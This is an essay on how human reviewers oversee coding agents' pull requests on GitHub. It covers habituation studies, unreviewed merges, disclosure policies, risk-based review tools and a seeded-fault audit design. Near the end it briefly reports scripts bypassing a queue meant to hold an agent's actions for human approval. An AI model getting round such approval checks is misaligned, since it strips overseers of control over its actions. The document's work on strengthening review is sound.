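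Records of public projects show what reviewers did when nobody was asking them about AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to examine whether reviewers become habituated, meaning that they check less carefully after seeing many acceptable changes. It covers 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, made by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub.

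The researchers used a within-reviewer design, which compares each reviewer with themselves over time. If strict reviewers did most of the work in January and lenient ones joined in June, the overall approval rate would rise even though no individual reviewer had changed. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. They also divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, and the table compares the first tenth with the last.

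| Reviews of agent pull requests | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between the two extremes, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Between the earlier and later halves, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. In the later half, 52% of the reviewers approved more often than before, 28% less often, and 20% equally often.

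Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews, and most of the rest were comments without a decision. A reviewer on GitHub can comment on a pull request twice before approving it, which counts as one approval in three reviews. If the agent's next pull request needs only one round of comments, the rate rises to one in two, although the reviewer approved both pull requests. Some of the increase in the approval rate may therefore come from shorter discussions.

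Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that these reviewers were inspecting the code less. But reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than one they want revised, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose even if reviewers were as careful as before.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so we can't tell from it whether people read the code more slowly or more quickly.

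### Checks for other explanations

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations. One is that approval changed for all reviewers with the date rather than with experience, perhaps because attitudes toward AI shifted during 2025. For each reviewer with enough data, they estimated how approval depended on experience and on the date. More experience went with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while later dates went with more approvals for only 46%. This suggests that experience matters more, but the two are hard to separate because everyone's experience grows over time and half of the reviewers had no more than 17 reviews.

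Another possibility is that later pull requests were easier to approve. The typical number of changed lines stayed about the same, so they probably weren't smaller, but the tasks may have been easier.

A comparison with 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects suggests that reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. In January 2025, 37.8% of those reviews were approvals, compared with 30.7% for agents' pull requests. By June, the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, while the agents' figure had risen to about 10 points above that.

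This comparison is useful but indirect. It follows monthly totals rather than individual reviewers because only 26 people had enough reviews of agent code in both periods. The people who still wrote code by hand in June, and their tasks, may also have differed from those in January, so fewer approvals of human-written code could reflect a change in what people submitted.

Approval of GitHub Copilot's pull requests rose by 9.1 points, but the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An improvement in Copilot alone could therefore explain much of the overall rise. However, among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This pattern would fit a change in the reviewers themselves, but the comparison includes very few people.

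In September 2026, a second paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), examined the wording of the comments in the same 11,429 reviews. It also found a rise in approval, but this is not a replication with new data. As reviewers grew used to agents, their comments stayed about as varied and as specific about the code, and about the same share asked for a change or raised a question. Average length barely changed (17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last). Yu, Liu and Zhang had expected the comments to become emptier. Experienced reviewers left fewer comments, but their comments seem to have been just as substantial.

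In the second paper, each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict. This is poor evidence of carelessness, because the differences had no common direction and a reviewer who moves to another part of a project will naturally write about other things.

### Better code or lower standards

Reviewers will approve more changes if more of the changes are sound. The reviewer in the earlier examples approves 80% of sound changes and 30% of faulty ones. If 40% of an agent's changes are faulty, this reviewer approves 60% of the agent's changes overall. If the faulty share falls to about 27%, the reviewer approves 66.7%. This 6.7-point rise is as large as the one between the earlier and later halves in the study, yet the reviewer's standards and skill have not changed.

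The agents probably did improve. According to Yu and colleagues, all four main agents received updates during 2025. In a METR study, maintainers who had not been told which model wrote which patch also found acceptable patches much more common from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Developers may also have become better at using agents. Someone who has worked with an agent for months knows which tasks it can handle and how to describe them, and may have written instructions for it about the project's conventions. If the same person reviews the results, they will approve more of them and have less to criticize. The checks described above can't rule out this explanation, because it depends on experience rather than the date, applies only to agents, and need not change the size of a pull request.

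Yu and colleagues favor habituation, perhaps made worse by a growing workload, but acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time. If agents improved, more approvals would be reasonable. Better code would also explain the drop in comments, since reviewers would have less to comment on. The number of faults that got through would distinguish the two explanations. If reviewers had become careless, the share of approved changes that later caused problems should have risen, or at least fallen more slowly than the share of submitted changes that were faulty.

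Carelessness remains plausible, because experiments on automation bias found that people check automation less when it has a good record, and ten sound changes in a row would give an agent such a record. Yu and colleagues describe the shift as small, at 0.25 standard deviations, and say its practical importance depends on how many defects follow.

### Pull requests that nobody reviewed

Reviewers can become lenient only about changes they look at. Agarwal and colleagues used the full pull request histories of a sample of public GitHub projects to measure the share of merged changes that had no human review. For agents' pull requests, the share was over 50% in mid-2025. By early 2026 it had fallen toward the rate for human-written ones, which stayed at about 14%.

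Agarwal and colleagues say this runs counter to the findings on habituation, because oversight appears to grow in one study and weaken in the other. But the two studies measure different things over mostly different periods. The habituation study covers January to July 2025 and includes only pull requests that somebody reviewed. The share of changes that get a review can rise while the average review becomes more superficial, because even a single hurried approval counts as a review.

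The high figure for mid-2025 may also overstate how much code was merged unchecked. Treude and Baltes point out that developers can review an agent's work in their conversation with it, which leaves no trace in the pull request. If they later began commenting on GitHub instead, the share without a review would fall even though they were checking no more than before. The mix of users could also have changed. Someone trying out an agent on a personal project may have no one to ask for a review, while a company team usually has someone.

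According to Agarwal and colleagues, some studies of project records find that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, while others find higher acceptance for Claude and Codex. Researchers also disagree about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's. Acceptance rates depend on the project, the task and the agent, so a higher or lower rate is weak evidence of whether reviewers are biased.

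### Author or reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but an agent may open one under its own account, and the developer who prompted it then appears in the record as a reviewer.

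Whether the developer who prompted an agent counts as a reviewer or as the author can reverse the conclusion about which pull requests go unreviewed more often. Suppose a project has 100 pull requests by agents and 100 by humans. Of the agent pull requests, nobody examined 10, only the developer who prompted the agent examined 40, and someone else examined 50. Of the human-written ones, 22 had no reviewer other than the author. Agent pull requests went unreviewed less often than human-written ones (10 against 22) if the prompting developer counts as a reviewer, but more often (50 against 22) if that developer counts as the author. The 40 and 22 are close to the reported shares, and the other numbers are invented.

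| The developer who prompted the agent counts as | Agent pull requests with independent review | Human pull requests with independent review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer | 90% | 78% |
| The author | 50% | 78% |

Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code in the first row, but much less in the second. Agarwal and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their own data and consider both ways of counting defensible.

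A developer reviewing an agent's code may read it with fresh eyes, unlike an author rereading their own work, but may also share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. For example, a developer might wrongly believe that a bank ignores repeated payment requests, and say so in the prompt. They are then unlikely to notice that the resulting code can charge a customer twice, though a colleague who knows the bank's rules might.

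Rahman and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues, who found that people involved in agents' pull requests often guide the agent instead of independently reviewing the code. A comment such as "now add the tests" counts as human activity in the record, even if the person who wrote it hasn't read the code.

Counting the developer as the author is safer for avoiding false acceptances, because a second person may catch what the developer overlooked. It also identifies the people Samsonov's complaint applies to, who judge work they requested, as the makers in the art contest did. Project records can't show how strict these developers are, because the records don't include the faults they fix before opening the pull request.

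## Ways to hold generated and human code to one standard

A team can't tell from its pull request records whether its reviewers go easier on AI-written code, but it can reduce how much the author affects their decisions. There is little direct evidence that any of the measures below makes reviewers treat AI-written and human-written code more alike. Most of the support for them comes from related experiments or from rules that projects have already adopted.

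### Criteria written before reading

A reviewer who decides what is acceptable while reading the code can ask for more or less depending on who wrote it. Written acceptance criteria make that harder. For payment code, one criterion might be that a retry must not charge the customer again if the bank processed the first payment but its reply got lost. The reviewer then has to check that case whether an agent or a colleague wrote the code.

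Some open-source projects already apply the same rules to all code. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined the rules on generative AI in 67 prominent projects. They classified 13 as "quality-first," meaning the projects mainly rely on their ordinary standards. For example, curl, a program for transferring data, applies its licensing and quality rules "independent if AI is used or not." Another 40 projects set special conditions for AI-assisted work, and 14 mostly exclude it. The study covers only written rules, so it can't show whether reviewers in the quality-first projects are more consistent.

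An experiment outside programming supports making people think before they accept an answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of 199 people in which steps that interrupted quick acceptance of AI advice reduced overreliance, although explanations of the advice had not. But criteria take time to write and can't list every possible fault, so a reviewer who checks only the listed cases may miss others.

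### Smaller changes and independent tests

Simpler changes help reviewers see faults, whatever their standards. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This supports keeping changes simple more than keeping them small, since even a single line can be hard to understand. But very large changes are a problem too. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, written with Claude Code, that led more than 80 developers to sign a petition against AI-assisted contributions.

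Splitting a change takes work, and it can hide faults in how the parts interact. One pull request might add payment retries while another changes how the program records payments. Each could look correct to a reviewer who never sees the other.

An author's tests may also repeat the author's mistake, a problem that independent tests address. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), language models wrote tests after reading code that contained a bug. Only about 3% of the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected version, while many did the opposite. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) also found that tests caught far fewer faults when models wrote them after the faulty code rather than independently of it.

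Tests should therefore come from the requirement. Switching to a different model may not help much if that model reads the faulty code first. Even a clear requirement does not guarantee good tests. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received a description of the intended behavior and inputs known to trigger the faults, but their tests caught at most about 30% of the faults. Someone has to check the tests' expected results, which takes some of the time the model saved.

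Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, makes the developer who submits code responsible for proving that it works. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, says developers must first run the code and see it do the right thing, then add an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. They should give the reviewer evidence along with the code, such as the commands they ran and the output. This rule works equally well for code typed by hand.

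The rule can still miss bugs. A test that checks only for a retry would satisfy it even if the code still charged customers twice. Running the code by hand would reveal the double charge only if the developer simulated a lost reply. The rule may also be hard to keep. Willison (2026) described a "disturbing realization" that vibe coding and responsible engineering with agents had started to converge in Willison's own work.

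### A second reviewer and a named owner

A second reviewer may offset the attachment and mistaken assumptions of the person who prompted the agent, though no experiment has tested this with code. This would take more of reviewers' time, which is already scarce in many projects. A team could require a second reviewer for every change that handles money or logins, but let the person who prompted the agent approve changes to a help page's wording without one. To keep one standard, the team would apply the same rule to changes written by hand.

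Many projects also want a person who can explain the change and answer for it. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) analyzed 281 open-source policies on AI contributions. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable. Such policies are still uncommon. The researchers found them in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects, and added 36 from other well-known projects and organizations.

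Robles and German (2026) studied 209 projects in *You can contribute if you*. All 34 that allow AI under specific conditions require contributors to understand what they submit. Under the policy of CloudNativePG, a project in Yang and colleagues' study, "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. These policies show what maintainers want, but not whether contributors comply or whether the code improves.

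A written explanation is weak proof of understanding, because a model can write one too. Reviewers can test understanding better by asking the owner in person, for example, which parts of the program the change affects and how to undo it. This is hardest on newcomers, who may have written a useful change without being able to defend every line.

The owner also needs the power to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that people should be responsible only for outcomes they can control, which requires authority, information, tools and time. A developer who has to approve fifty agent changes in a morning doesn't have time to review them properly, and so can't fairly be held responsible for them.

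### The dispute over authorship labels

Projects disagree about whether contributors should say that they used AI. Nearly half of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied require disclosure, 4.6% say it is unnecessary, and the rest give no guidance. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined instruction files that developers write for agents. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it.

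A project may ban one kind of label without wanting to hide the use of AI. RustPython forbids the line that names an agent as co-author but requires one that names it as an assistant. The Linux kernel project stopped requiring contributors to name the model because it did not want to advertise companies' products.

The main argument for labeling AI-written code is that it may prompt better checking. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed more bugs, though they also reported more effort. Developers disagree about how useful such information is. For *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers about seeing the history of an author's work with AI. One said it would show "which sections to look at more," while another did not care where the code came from if it worked and looked good.

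The main argument against a label is that it may penalize the author, as it did at the large Chinese technology company. Contributors who expect a penalty have a reason to hide their AI use. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) notes that developers may emphasize, hide or blur it depending on what they think others will approve of. A disclosure rule could then mainly hurt contributors who are honest about using AI. The Deno project promises not to penalize AI use and rejects pull requests it suspects of undisclosed use, but a promise can't remove a reviewer's bias. Yang and colleagues say little is known about how many contributors follow such rules.

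Labels may also become less effective as AI use spreads. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that by early 2026, close to 30% of GitHub projects and 76% of new ones had adopted coding agents. When nearly every change is labeled, reviewers can no longer use the label to tell which changes need extra care, and they may stop noticing it. This prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it in code review.

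More detailed labels could preserve some of the information. The Kornia project distinguishes human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated code, but acknowledges that the boundary between the last two is unclear. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that many policies require disclosure only for "significant" or "meaningful" use without defining those words. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether the contributor understands the code.

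### Judging first and revealing the source later

Academic conferences have faced a similar dispute over authors' names. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) describes a compromise at ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference. Reviewers submitted their first reviews without seeing the authors' names, then learned the names and could change their reviews. Most reviewers said they did not know who the authors were and could not guess. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) found that at three other conferences, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess of an author's identity. These figures show that hiding names can keep reviewers from identifying authors, but not that it made the decisions fairer.

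A code reviewer could check a change against written criteria and record a decision before seeing who or what wrote it. The review tool would then reveal the source and the person responsible for the change. The reviewer could still change the decision but would have to give a reason. Each change would have an accountable owner, and the team would have a record of how often learning the source changes a decision.

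Hiding the source is harder for code than for papers, because members of a small team often know who is working on what, and agents have recognizable habits. Hiding it also means the reviewer can't question the author during the first stage and doesn't know which changes are generated. Knowing this is useful if an agent's changes are faulty more often than a colleague's, because the reviewer can then check them more closely. Someone else could instead run extra tests on the agent's changes and give the reviewer only the results.

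### Directing attention by risk

Reviewers can also decide where to look based on what a change could break. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) designed a review tool with people who regularly review AI-written changes to several files at once. Seventeen took part in the first workshop, and seven returned for a second. Participants listed 64 problems, sorted them into four groups, and voted on which groups were dangerous. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes. Agents present risky and routine code with the same confidence, so reviewers don't know which parts deserve the most attention.

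Reviewers using the proposed tool start with an overview of the whole change, then look at the risk in each file, and finally read the code in the smallest pieces that work on their own. The tool rates files and lines as riskier if developers have rarely changed them. It could rate a colleague's code in the same way, which would let a team base its scrutiny on risk, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

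In a survey, 43 practitioners rated the three levels between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, with the small pieces rated highest, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. But they had only watched a demonstration, and about a third had attended the earlier workshops. The survey shows that practitioners like the idea, but it didn't test whether they would catch more faults. The tool might even make them miss some, because it uses a language model to mark code with red, yellow and green lights, and a reviewer who trusts a wrong green light may skip the faulty line.

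### An audit with seeded faults

A team can check whether an AI or human label makes its reviewers more lenient by showing them the same seeded faults under both labels. It assigns the labels at random, gives each reviewer equal numbers of both, and never shows anyone the same change twice. It decides beforehand what counts as accepting a fault, then compares the false acceptance rates for the two labels.

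Suppose reviewers accept 30% of the faulty changes under the human label and 42% under the AI label, as in the earlier signal detection example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the team needs this many reviews per label:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.58) / (0.42 − 0.30)² ≈ 247

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps.

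| False acceptance, human label | False acceptance, AI label | Reviews needed per label |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | about 1,370 |
| 30% | 42% | about 247 |
| 30% | 50% | about 90 |
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |

Ten developers who each did two audit reviews a month would need about two years to reach 247 reviews per label. Most teams will have to pool their data with other teams or settle for finding only large gaps. They may need more reviews than the table shows, because the formula treats every review as independent, and reviews by the same person are not.

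Suppose several teams together collect 250 reviews per label and find 75 false acceptances under the human label and 105 under the AI label. The difference is 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 20). That would be good evidence that reviewers are more lenient toward AI-labeled code, though the size of the effect would remain uncertain. A small audit that finds no significant difference would not show that reviewers treat both labels equally.

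The audit should also include sound changes, so that the team can tell whether reviewers are applying a lower standard or missing more flaws. This takes even more data. For example, detecting a rise in the approval rate for sound changes from 80% to 88% requires about 325 reviews of such changes per label. Teams should repeat the audit periodically, since reviewers may check less carefully as they get used to an agent.

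To keep the faults away from customers, the team should run the audit in a separate copy of the code, disconnected from live systems. Blocking the merge button is not enough, because safeguards like this can be bypassed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a queue meant to hold an agent's actions for human approval, which some scripts bypassed when a component was missing. Someone who is not a reviewer in the audit should list the seeded changes, close each one after the decision, and then search the real code base to confirm that none got in.

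False labels deceive reviewers, so the team should ask for their consent beforehand. It can tell them that audits will happen and may include misleading information, without saying which changes are involved or what the audits measure. It also needs permission from any colleague whose name it puts on faulty code.

After the last review, the organizers should ask reviewers who they thought had written each change. They should then reveal the true sources, explain every fault and let reviewers withdraw their results. Managers should see only group totals. If individual results could affect someone's pay, reviewers would have a reason to try to spot the audit instead of reviewing as they normally do.
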